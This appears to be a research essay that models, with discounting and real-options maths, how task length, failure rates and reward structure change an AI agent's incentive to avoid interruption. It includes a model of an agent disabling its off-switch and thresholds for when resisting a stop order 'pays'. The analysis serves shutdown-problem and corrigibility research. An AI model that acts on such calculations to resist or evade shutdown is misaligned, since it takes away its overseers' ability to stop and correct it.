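# Does task difficulty and duration raise an agent's incentive to avoid interruption?

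## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps and chooses most of those steps itself. Whoever runs it needs to be able to stop it. Since at least 2008, writers on AI safety have argued that a goal-directed agent would have a reason to prevent people from stopping it, because a stopped agent gets nothing more done. There is far less work on how strong that reason is, or on whether a longer or harder task makes it stronger.

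Suppose an agent is 40 hours into a 50-hour job when its overseer, the person or system entitled to interrupt it, tells it to stop. The agent earns nothing until it finishes the job. If the stop is permanent and nobody saves the work, the agent loses the whole payoff. If the overseer wipes the work and restarts the job, the agent can still earn the payoff, but needs another 50 hours instead of ten. A pause until the next morning only delays the payoff. All three count as interruptions, meaning any stop from outside before the task is done.

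Whether the agent has more reason to avoid the same stop order at the start of the 50-hour job or at hour 40 depends on which of two quantities we mean. The first is how much the agent loses if it is stopped. That loss is larger at hour 40, because a payoff ten hours away is worth more than one 50 hours away. The finished work matters only because it brings the payoff closer, since a consistent agent considers only what lies ahead. The second quantity is how much the agent would gain from an arrangement that rules out interruptions altogether. That gain may be larger at the start, when there are still 50 hours in which somebody might step in.

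### Why a goal gives a reason to keep going

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) traces the standard argument that agents have an incentive to avoid shutdown to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Staying in operation seems to be one of them. In the best-known version, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The argument requires only that the agent has a goal it can't reach while switched off, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence.

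Thorstad lays the argument out in steps. Self-preservation raises an agent's chance of reaching its goal; so agents with such goals will probably pursue self-preservation; so they will probably avoid shutdown. He objects to the move from the first step to the second. An agent may have several goals at once, respect for human preferences among them, and a stop that hurts one goal may serve another. Until somebody specifies the goals and their weights, nothing follows about what the agent will do. (His main target is the use of the argument to support claims about existential catastrophe, which needs still stronger premises. The point about weights applies to an ordinary 50-hour job just as well.)

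The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to ask how large the incentive is. If avoiding a stop takes effort or time, or conflicts with the agent's goal of doing as its overseer asks, then it matters whether the agent would lose 2 or 70 by being stopped.

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues named the engineering side of this the shutdown problem. They wanted a "corrigible" agent, which tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, and preserves their ability to correct it as the system evolves. Elliott Thornley's 2024 formulation is narrower. His agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement makes the problem hard, since an agent with no goals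 is easy to switch off. Thornley and Soares's group have each proved theorems about how hard it is to meet all the requirements at once.

The statement that an agent "would resist" a stop can mean three things. The agent may have an incentive to avoid the stop, meaning that avoiding it would serve the agent's goal. It may have a disposition to avoid stops, meaning that it tends to avoid them, for whatever reason. Or it may have an ability to avoid them, such as knowing how to edit the script that shuts it down. Thorstad uses his dog as an example of an incentive without the matching disposition. When the dog picks up something foul on a walk, it would rather eat it but drops it when told to.

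Interruption resistance is behaviour that prevents or delays an interruption, whatever its cause. Observers can see this behaviour, but its cause is hard to infer. A language model that keeps working after a stop notice may be pursuing its goal, repeating a habit from training, or misreading its instructions. Ability also complicates the inference, because an agent that can finish a 50-hour job can probably also get around a shutdown script. Task length and resistance could therefore be correlated in the data even if length had no effect on the incentive. The calculations that follow concern only the incentive.

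### Two measures of what a stop costs

The notation is light. "Gain" means whatever the agent's goal counts as better, and the base numbers are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base number |
|---|---|---|
| T | Remaining length: the hours the agent still needs | 50 at the start, 10 at hour 40 |
| R | Completion reward, which arrives once, when the task is finished | 100 |
| u | Flow reward, which the agent earns in every hour it works | 0 |
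| r | Discount rate: how fast later gains lose weight | 0.01 per hour |
| λ | Interruption rate: the chance per hour that an interruption arrives | 0.02 per hour |
| h | Failure rate: the chance per hour of an error that ruins the task | 0 |
| V | Continuation value: the expected gain from carrying on, discounted to now | depends on the rest |
| S | Value after a stop: what the agent still expects once interrupted | 0 (permanent stop, nothing saved) |

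A patient agent has a low discount rate r. Models that count time in steps use a discount factor γ instead, which is close to 1 for a patient agent. For example, an r of 0.01 per hour corresponds to a γ of about 0.99 per one-hour step. If the interruption rate λ is 0.02 per hour, an interruption comes once every 50 hours on average.

The loss if stopped now is V minus S, where V already allows for the chance of a later interruption. The value of removing the risk is the most the agent would give up now to be free of interruption for the rest of the task. The agent might give up money, or it might accept delay, extra effort, or worse work.

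Put the 50-hour job into these terms, assuming that any stop is permanent and that the agent makes no fatal errors. The chance of getting through T hours without an interruption is e^(−λT), and discounting shrinks the reward by e^(−rT), so

V = R · e^(−(r + λ)T).

Without the risk of interruption, the job would be worth R · e^(−rT). The price of removing the risk is the gap between the two:

price = R · e^(−rT) − R · e^(−(r + λ)T).

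At the start, with 50 hours to go, V is 22.3 and the risk-free value is 60.7. The agent would lose 22.3 if it were stopped immediately, and would give up as much as 38.3 to remove the risk. At hour 40, V has risen to 74.1 and the risk-free value to 90.5. The agent would now lose 74.1 if it were stopped immediately, but would give up at most 16.4 to remove the risk.

So over the same 40 hours, the agent's loss from being interrupted more than triples, while the value to it of removing the risk of interruption falls by more than half. At the start, removing the risk is worth more than everything the agent currently expects to get, because over 50 hours the risk takes away most of the job's expected value. The loss is the difference between a risky future and nothing, whereas the value of removing the risk is the difference between a safe future and a risky one. The loss measures what the agent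 stands to lose when an overseer is about to switch it off, and the value of removing the risk is the most it would give up at the start to prevent that.

### Projects that can be given up

So far the agent has had no say in whether it stops. Finance also studies projects whose owners can choose to stop them. For example, a firm halfway through building a factory can abandon the project if the market collapses. The right to do this, without any duty to, is called an abandonment option. It is a type of real option, "real" because such options concern factories, mines and research programmes rather than shares.

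A project that an agent can abandon is worth at least as much to it as the same project with a duty to finish, and usually more. Suppose the last stage of a project costs 30, and before paying, the agent learns whether the result will be worth 100 or only 10, with even odds. Ignoring discounting, an agent that must finish expects 55 minus 30, or 25. An agent that may quit pays the 30 only after good news, so it nets 70 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 35. The option to quit is worth the difference of 10 because it avoids a loss of 20 half the time.

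An interruption ends the job as quitting does, but someone else makes the decision. If the overseer permanently stops the job before the news arrives, the agent that was free to quit loses 35 and the committed one loses 25. The free agent loses more because the option to quit had improved its prospects. If the stop comes after bad news, the free agent loses nothing, because it was about to quit anyway, while the committed agent gains 20. The committed agent therefore has a reason to bring about a stop, which Thornley's conditions rule out, along with preventing one. These values follow from ordinary option reasoning, which nobody seems to have applied in print to the interruption of AI agents.

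### What "difficult" can mean

People call a task difficult when it takes long, will probably go wrong, or uses a lot of resources. The model represents these separately, as a larger T, a larger h, and a loss in every hour of work (a negative u). They need separate treatment because they don't all move the incentive to avoid interruption in the same direction. For the agent at hour 40 in the earlier example, removing the risk is worth 16.4. Doubling its remaining time to 20 hours raises that value to 27.0, while leaving the time at ten hours and adding a failure rate of 0.02 lowers it to 13.4.

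The usual measure for AI agents doesn't separate task difficulty from duration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades each task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the human task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Human time is a decent but uneven guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. It rises much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases in length.

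METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean an even chance on every task, and a constant failure rate h is a simplification. Much of an agent's uncertainty may be about which kind of task it has been given, and it can find this out as it works.

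### How long agents' tasks now are

With the base numbers, removing the risk of interruption from a six-minute task is worth about 0.2 out of 100 to an agent. The agent would gain almost nothing by dealing with the switch, so the question had little practical importance while agents did only short tasks.

AI agents no longer do only short jobs. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest horizon METR had measured at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that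 take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend deserves more trust than any single estimate. The interval around that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five of them. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November suite are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

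Time-horizon estimates also depend on the tasks used. METR's original suite consists of well-specified work that a computer can grade, and the November update added some work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed evaluations for METR staff, the staff found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the companies' own data on internal work to calculate that, at 80% reliability, estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If he is right, agents are much less likely to succeed at messy real work than the headline estimates suggest. But a lower chance of finishing doesn't necessarily mean a shorter run, because an agent can work for hours before it fails.

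Two features of METR's measure affect how its figures fit the model. First, METR counts only coherent work that nobody could trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Coherent work suits a completion reward R, while the batch of maths problems is closer to a flow reward u because it pays off piece by piece. Second, the horizon is in human hours, whereas T is in the agent's hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent is five times faster, a 40-hour human week becomes an eight-hour run, for which removing the risk is worth about 14. The 50-hour run in the opening example would correspond to about 250 hours of human work, well beyond the working week that Faisal reports.

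## How the remaining length of a task changes the cost of being stopped

With the base numbers, the most an agent would give up to protect a task from interruption rises with the task's length and then falls. It is 0.2 for a six-minute task, 14 for an eight-hour task and 38 for a 50-hour task, but only 13 for a 200-hour task with the same reward. The fall depends on the assumptions that the whole reward comes at the end and that the agent discounts the future.

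### A random stop works like a higher discount rate

In the formula for a completion reward, V = R · e^(−(r + λ)T), the discount rate r and the interruption rate λ affect V only through their sum. If the remaining T hours are split into short slices of length dt, an interruption arrives in each slice with probability λ·dt. The agent therefore gets through all T/dt slices uninterrupted with probability (1 − λ·dt)^(T/dt), which approaches e^(−λT) as the slices shrink. Discounting has the same form, since each slice of delay reduces the present value of the reward by a fraction r·dt, leaving e^(−rT) of it after T hours.

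An agent that discounts at 1% an hour and faces a 2% hourly chance of being stopped values the job as much as an agent that discounts at 3% an hour and faces no risk of being stopped.

*Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) showed that the risk of death makes people discount future enjoyment more heavily. Yaari credited this insight to Irving Fisher's 1930 work, according to *A Life-Cycle Overlapping-Generations Model of the Small Open Economy* (Heijdra and Romp, 2005). If the chance of death is constant, the total discount rate is the ordinary discount rate plus the death rate.

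The same step appears in real-options analysis. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) added λ to the discount rate to value an investment opportunity that could become worthless at any moment. They took this result from Robert Merton. In their 1994 textbook, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave the rule for projects that may suddenly end. In *Effects of Creative Destruction on the Size and Timing of an Investment*, Balter, Huisman and Kort (2021) applied it to firms whose product may become obsolete because of a rival's invention.

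Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, uses the equivalence in the other direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) restates a 1970 result that an endless task with discount factor γ is equivalent to an undiscounted task that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. So a γ of 0.99 could describe an impatient agent, or a perfectly patient one with a 1% chance of being stopped at each step.

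Those two agents would lose the same amount if they were stopped now, but they would give up very different amounts to remove the risk. For a 50-hour job with a combined rate of 0.03, V is 22.3 however the rate divides between r and λ. If the rate is all impatience, the agent would give up nothing, because there is no risk to remove. If it is all interruption risk, the agent would give up 77.7. An observer who knew only how much the agent valued its task couldn't work out how much it would give up for protection.

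However, *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that a constant γ may misrepresent random termination when the chance of it depends on the agent's situation or actions, such as when an overseer steps in whenever the agent does something alarming. The agent may also not know λ. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that if the agent's beliefs about λ follow a gamma distribution (a bell-like or decaying curve over positive numbers), the chance of getting through t hours is 1/(1 + t/β)^α, where α and β set the shape of the curve and the average rate is α/β.

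With α = 1 and β = 50, the average rate is still 0.02 per hour, but the chance of getting through 200 hours is 20% instead of 2%, because the rate may turn out to be low. The value of removing the risk still rises and then falls with length, peaking at about 30 at 50 hours.

Replacing the random stop with a fixed deadline at its average arrival time, 50 hours, introduces errors. Andor and Dülk (2013), in *Present value under uncertain asset life*, worked out the error for an asset that pays a steady income. As long as the discount rate exceeds the income's growth rate, the shortcut overstates the value by up to about 30%. With the base numbers, the overstatement is 18%. The shortcut is much worse for a completion reward, because it treats a 49-hour job as certain to finish and a 51-hour job as worthless, when their true chances of finishing before the stop are 38% and 36%.

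### One reward at the end

For a completion reward of 100, the two measures change with remaining length as follows.

| Remaining length T | Value without risk | Chance of an interruption | Loss if stopped now | Price of removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 95.1 | 10% | 86.1 | 9.1 |
| 55 hours | 57.7 | 67% | 19.2 | 38.5 |
| 200 hours | 13.5 | 98% | 0.25 | 13.3 |

An agent loses about 3% less from being stopped for each extra hour of work it has left. With 200 hours left, it loses almost nothing when somebody stops it, because it was very unlikely to finish.

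The price behaves differently because it is the value without risk multiplied by the chance of an interruption:

price = R · e^(−rT) · (1 − e^(−λT)).

A longer task is more likely to be interrupted, which raises the expected loss from interruption, but its reward also comes later, which lowers that loss. In a short task the first effect dominates, and the expected loss is roughly RλT, or 2 for every hour of work. In a very long task an interruption is nearly certain, so extra length adds hardly any risk and the loss falls because the reward is delayed.

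Setting the derivative of the price to zero gives the turning point:

r · e^(−rT) = (r + λ) · e^(−(r + λ)T), so T = ln(1 + λ/r) / λ.

With the base numbers, the gap between the risk-free and risky values stops growing at 55 hours. This is because, at that length, one more hour reduces the risk-free value of 57.7 by 1% and the risky value of 19.2 by 3%, which is 0.58 in both cases.

The turning point moves with both rates. If the interruption rate rises to 0.1 per hour, the peak comes at 24 hours, and the price there is about 72. If interruptions are very rare, the peak approaches 1/r, or 100 hours, and the price there is tiny. Patience matters more. At a discount rate of 0.001 per hour the price keeps rising until 152 hours and reaches 82. For an agent that doesn't discount at all, it is R(1 − e^(−λT)), which only rises, towards the full 100. (Elliott Thornley has proved a more general theorem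 about patience and the costs an agent will bear to control a shutdown button, which comes later.)

The undiscounted case occurs in practice. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a reward at the end of each episode and a γ of either 0.99 or 1 in its experiments. It also shows why a designer might prefer 1. When an episode can end early, discounting favours quick success over likely success, and γ = 1 removes that bias while the total reward stays finite. The trained agent may not have a goal with exactly that discount rate. Still, developers who want agents to finish long jobs reliably rather than hurry through short ones have a reason to train with little discounting, and the loss from being stopped then keeps rising with the remaining task length over a much wider range.

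Even an impatient agent would always give up a larger share of a job's risk-free value to avoid interruption as the job gets longer. That share equals the chance of an interruption, which is 10% for a five-hour job, 67% for a 55-hour job and 98% for a 200-hour job. The agent would give up nearly all of the 200-hour job's risk-free value, but a job that long is worth little to an impatient agent.

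### Rewards that arrive hour by hour

Now suppose the agent earns u for every hour it works and nothing extra for finishing. An agent that monitors a server or answers a stream of requests is closer to this case. Its continuation value is the sum of all the hourly rewards, each shrunk by the discounting and the risk up to that hour:

V = u · (1 − e^(−(r + λ)T)) / (r + λ).

Without the risk, r replaces r + λ in both places, and the price is again the difference:

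price = u · (1 − e^(−rT)) / r − u · (1 − e^(−(r + λ)T)) / (r + λ).

For u = 1, the price is about 0.2 with five hours remaining, 15 with 55 hours and 53 with 200 hours. It keeps rising with remaining length and approaches 67 for an endless task. The loss also rises, from 4.6 to 26.9 to 33.3 at the same three lengths, whereas it fell with a completion reward.

A flow reward is equivalent to a long row of small completion rewards, one for each hour. Removing the risk adds something to every one of them. A longer task keeps the rewards it already had and adds more at the far end, so the total can't fall. The rewards around hour 55 contribute most, and those around hour 200 contribute less. This also explains why the price starts so low. A five-hour task has little to lose and little time in which to lose it, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the price. (The levels for u = 1 and R = 100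 aren't comparable, since five hours of flow pay only 5 in total.)

An agent that earns a positive reward at every step also has a reason to make the task longer, because learning favours staying in the episode whether or not that gets the task done. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this problem "survival bias" in agents that learn from examples. If every step earns a negative reward, the agent tends to end the episode as soon as it can.

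*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes two tasks that differ only in the reward for each step. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The best policy is to keep moving if the reward is 1 per step, and to end the episode immediately if it is −1. An interruption would therefore hurt the first agent and help the second, even though both have the same number of steps available.

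Most real tasks probably mix the two kinds of reward. A software agent, for example, may get some credit for each test its code passes and more for a working product. The loss from being stopped during a mixed task is the sum of the losses from each kind of reward. How that loss changes with the remaining length of the task depends on how much of the reward comes at the end.

### When longer jobs pay more

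So far a 200-hour job has had the same reward of 100 as a five-hour job, which is unrealistic. If the reward reflects the labour a task takes, a better first guess is that R grows in proportion to T. Let R = 2T, so that the reward for the 50-hour job is still 100.

The loss then rises with length before it falls, from 8.6 for a five-hour job to a maximum of 24.5 at 33 hours, then down to 1.0 at 200 hours. The price keeps rising for much longer jobs, from 0.9 at five hours to 38 at 50 hours and 66 at about 123 hours. At 200 hours it is still 53, four times what it was with a fixed reward.

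A longer job increases the loss from being stopped if each extra hour raises the reward by more than r + λ, which is 3% with the base numbers. The value lost to the risk of interruption is certain to rise if each extra hour raises the reward by at least r, or 1%, because the value without risk then doesn't fall while the chance of an interruption grows. A reward proportional to length meets the 3% condition up to 33 hours and the 1% condition up to 100 hours.

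Whether longer tasks give an agent more to lose depends partly on how developers set rewards. If every finished task earns the same reward regardless of length, the agent loses less from an immediate stop when it has a long task ahead than when it has a short one. If big projects earn far more than small ones, it loses more with the longer task over much of the range. The amount the agent would give up to remove the risk of being stopped is less sensitive to how rewards are set. In the cases above, that amount rises with length for jobs up to about 55 hours at the base rates, and for longer jobs too if the reward keeps pace with length or the agent is patient.

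### As the work proceeds

Comparing a long job with a short one is different from following one job over time. Take two 50-hour jobs with a total reward of 100 each, where one gives the full reward at the end and the other gives 2 per hour. The values below assume that the agent is still running at each point.

| Hours worked | Loss, paid at the end | Price, paid at the end | Loss, paid hourly | Price, paid hourly |
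|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3 | 38.3 | 51.8 | 26.9 |
| 25 | 47.2 | 30.6 | 35.2 | 9.1 |
| 40 | 74.1 | 16.4 | 17.3 | 1.8 |
| 49 | 97.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 50 (finished) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a completion reward, the loss from being stopped rises towards 100 as the task progresses, and an agent stopped an hour before the end loses nearly the whole reward. Once the agent has collected the reward, being stopped no longer reduces what it gets from this task. With an hourly reward, the loss shrinks throughout, because the agent keeps what it has already earned and has fewer hours left in which to earn more.

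These figures leave out sunk costs, which also influence people and perhaps language models. If the overseer saves the work, the value after a stop, S, is above zero, so the loss is smaller.

In a job longer than 55 hours, the loss from being stopped rises until 55 hours remain, then falls. For the 200-hour job, it is 13 at the start and 38 if the agent gets through the first 145 hours. Progress therefore raises both measures for most of the 200-hour job.

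Few agents stop existing when they finish one task, so it may be unrealistic to assume that the loss from being stopped drops to zero at the end. Suppose the agent cares about an endless series of 50-hour jobs, each worth 100 on completion, and a permanent stop ends the series. A stop just before it finishes a job would lose it 129, and a stop just after would still lose it 29, the expected value of all the later jobs. At that moment, the agent would give up as much as 125 for protection from being stopped. This is more than three times the amount for a single job, because the protection covers the whole series. T should therefore be the time span of the agent's goal, which may be much longer than its current job.

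### Saklakov's endless task

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers the limiting case of a task that never ends. His agent earns a reward u in each step and faces a fixed chance p per step that people will switch it off permanently. It can also "confront" them, for instance by disabling the off-switch. Confrontation always succeeds and permanently removes the risk, but the agent loses a fixed amount C and one step's reward. In the notation used here, p corresponds to λ and the discount factor γ corresponds to r.

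If the agent leaves the switch alone, each later step counts for γ(1 − p) times the one before it, so

V = u / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If it confronts, it expects γu/(1 − γ) − C. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01 these come to 50.25u and 99u − C. Confrontation therefore pays if it costs less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward. (The price of removing the risk in the sense used so far is 49.75. The difference is the step the agent loses while acting.)

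In a second example, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, and the threshold falls to 3.74. The danger per step is ten times greater, yet the agent would give up only a thirteenth as much to escape it. The risk removes roughly half of the future's value in both examples, but the less patient agent's future is worth only about a tenth as much to begin with.

Most of the result comes from assuming that the task never ends. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the threshold drops from 48.75 to 6.6 if the task ends after 50 steps. It is negative if the task ends after ten, so the agent wouldn't confront anyone even without a penalty, because the lost step is worth more than the protection. Confrontation without a penalty is worthwhile only if the task lasts at least 16 steps. Saklakov also shows that the threshold grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but this depends on the task being endless. If the total reward is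 finite, the threshold is bounded no matter how patient the agent is.

His model also leaves out failure. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q, and a failed attempt gets the agent switched off permanently. In the endless task with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the attempt is worthwhile only if q exceeds about 51%, even when C is zero. For a single job with a completion reward, and an attempt that takes no time and has no other cost, the condition is

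q > e^(−λT).

An attempt to avoid interruption is worthwhile for the agent only if it is more likely to succeed than the agent is to finish the job undisturbed without it. The attempt's chance of success must therefore exceed 82% with ten hours left, 37% with 50 hours and 2% with 200. The discount rate doesn't affect these thresholds. The longer the remaining job, the lower the chance of success an agent would accept, because an agent close to finishing has more to lose if the attempt fails.

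This applies to an agent that acts before anyone has decided to stop it. Once a permanent stop is certain unless the agent averts it, continuing without resisting is worth zero, and a failed attempt leaves the agent no worse off in this model. Even a 10% chance of averting the stop is then worth a tenth of V, or 7.4 with ten hours left and 2.2 with 50. An agent near the end of a job therefore has less reason to take risks before a stop is ordered and more reason to resist an order that has already arrived.

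Because conditions are assumed not to change, every step of the endless task looks like the one before it, so an agent that would ever confront should do so immediately. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made success more likely or reduced what the agent must give up to achieve it. In a task that ends, waiting can be the better choice even if neither of those changes.

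Suppose protection that always works costs 20 whenever the agent buys it, and the reward is 100 on completion. With less than about 13 hours to go, protection is worth less than 20 to the agent, so it never buys. With between 13 and 120 hours to go, it buys at once. With 200 hours to go, even the protected job is worth only 13.5, less than the protection costs. The agent then does better to work unprotected for 80 hours and buy when 120 remain than to buy immediately or never buy. It will get that far only about one time in five, and if it is stopped first, it has saved the 20. McDonald and Siegel made the underlying point about investment that a decision-maker has to compare acting now with acting later, as well as with doing nothing.

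## Difficulty: lower odds of success, higher costs and the option to give up

Until now the agent has been certain to finish any job that nobody interrupts, and the work has used no resources. On a hard job, the agent may ruin the work through a mistake or use up resources worth more than the result. Either problem lowers the job's value to the agent, so an agent usually has less reason to protect a hard job than an easy one of the same length. The main exceptions are hard jobs with much larger rewards, and jobs whose hard part is over but would have to be repeated after a restart.

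### A constant risk of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used METR's results on 170 tasks to propose the simplest model of failure, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The task's length is measured by how long it takes a human. The agent's chance of completing a task of T hours is then e^(−hT), where h is its hourly failure rate. This is the formula for getting through T hours without an interruption, with h in place of λ. As with radioactive decay, each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, for example from 50% to 25%.

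Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks that the agent must all get right, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. His model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, METR measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. His curve fitted the data about as well as METR's with one fewer parameter, although he judged the fit without a formal statistical test.

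The model fits people badly. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, the 12-hour figure would be 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the true gap is even larger than he states.)

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a re-analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve. The chance of success on a task of length T is then e^(−(T/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, and were significantly below 1 for every model.

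However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that a success curve can't establish that the failure rate falls during a task. Each task has only one length, so the curve compares different tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant rate of 0.01. The average rate is 0.055 at the start but 0.023 among the tasks the agent hasn't failed after 20 hours, because most of those are the easier ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but differing failure rates, the fitted k was 0.53, close to the figure that had persuaded Ord.

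If an agent's repeated runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, the tasks must differ in difficulty. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to correct for these differences and found no evidence of a falling rate. In the main analysis of METR's newer data, the rate appeared to rise during a task for nine of the ten most capable models. But that result disappeared for all ten when the analysis included only tasks with measured human times.

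The correction also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on chains of arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain had 48 steps. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. In a later experiment with the model's recommended settings, most of the extra errors came in the last six of those 24 steps, and none came in the first six. Arithmetic chains aren't much like agents' usual work, but the result suggests some steps can be harder when they belong to a longer task.

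The amount an agent would lose by being interrupted grows fastest when most of the risk of failure comes early in the task. For example, an agent might have a 50-hour job that it would complete 22% of the time if nobody interrupted it. With the base discount and interruption rates, the agent loses 5 if it is stopped at the start, whatever the value of k. If it is stopped halfway through and hasn't failed by then, it loses 22 with a constant failure rate, 28 with k = 0.6 (more of the risk comes early) and 15 with k = 2 (more of the risk comes late).

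### What failure does to the cost of a stop

An error that ruins the task ends the agent's hope of a reward just as a permanent stop does. The failure rate therefore joins the other two rates in the formulas for a completion reward:

V = R · e^(−(r + λ + h)T)

price = R · e^(−(r + h)T) · (1 − e^(−λT)).

For the 50-hour job, a failure rate of 0.03 per hour lowers the loss from an immediate stop from 22.3 to 5.0. It also lowers the value of removing the risk from 38.3 to 8.6, because protection from the overseer is worth less to an agent that will probably fail on its own. This value now peaks at a job length of ln(1 + λ/(r + h))/λ, which drops from about 55 hours to 20, and the peak value drops from 38 to 15.

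If an attempt to avoid interruption has no downside for the agent unless it fails, the minimum chance of success that justifies the attempt is still e^(−λT), whatever the task's failure rate. This is because a higher failure rate reduces the task's value by the same proportion with or without protection. An agent with a nearly hopeless task would therefore take the same gamble as one with an easy task, but would sacrifice much less for protection.

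These results don't depend much on assuming a constant failure rate, except for very long jobs. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length like the strength of an opponent in chess. An agent with a 50% horizon of H then succeeds at a task of length T with probability H/(H + T). On a task four times as long as its horizon, it succeeds 20% of the time, compared with 6% under a constant failure rate.

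A failure rate of 0.03 gives a half-life of 23 hours. With the same 50% horizon, the three curves lead to these prices:

| Success curve | Length at which the price peaks | Peak price | Price for a 100-hour job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 20 hours | 14.8 | 1.6 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 28 hours | 14.9 | 6.0 |
| Bradley–Terry | 25 hours | 14.7 | 6.0 |

The data are weakest for long jobs, where the choice of curve matters most. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours of human work are unreliable with its January task suite.

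Recent agents probably fail at a rate above 0.03 per hour of their own running time. If an agent works five times as fast as people, a horizon of 12 human hours (roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6) implies a rate of 0.29, and the price peaks at only 2.4, for a three-hour job. At the same speed, a horizon of a 40-hour working week implies a rate of 0.087 and a peak price of 6.9, for a nine-hour job. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in human times of a factor of 2.3, which would change these failure rates by the same factor.

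More reliable agents therefore have more to gain from protection, even if their rewards stay the same. These failure rates are averages over very different tasks. For a task the agent always completes, h is close to zero and the higher figures for an easy job apply.

### Work that costs the agent something

Suppose each hour of work costs the agent c. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that METR's trend in task length leaves out what the work costs. The developer's computing bill counts towards c only if the agent's goal includes it, for example because training penalised the agent for using more computing time. If the goal doesn't include running costs, c is zero, and the agent has no reason to quit a job just because it is expensive.

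Without any risk of interruption, the job is worth

V = R · e^(−(r + h)T) − c · (1 − e^(−(r + h)T)) / (r + h).

The first term is the expected reward, discounted to the present. The second is the hourly cost times the discounted number of hours the agent expects to work, which is less than T because a fatal error may end the job early.

For example, a 20-hour job with a reward of 100, a discount rate of 0.01 and a failure rate of 0.03 has an expected discounted reward of 44.9, and the agent expects to work 13.8 discounted hours. V is therefore 31 if each hour costs 1, and −10 if each hour costs 4. In the second case, an agent that is free to quit won't do the job, so it loses nothing if it is stopped. If it were forced to continue, it would expect to lose 10.

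The agent breaks even at an hourly cost of 3.26. For a given cost, it should carry on only if the remaining length is below

T = ln(1 + R(r + h)/c) / (r + h).

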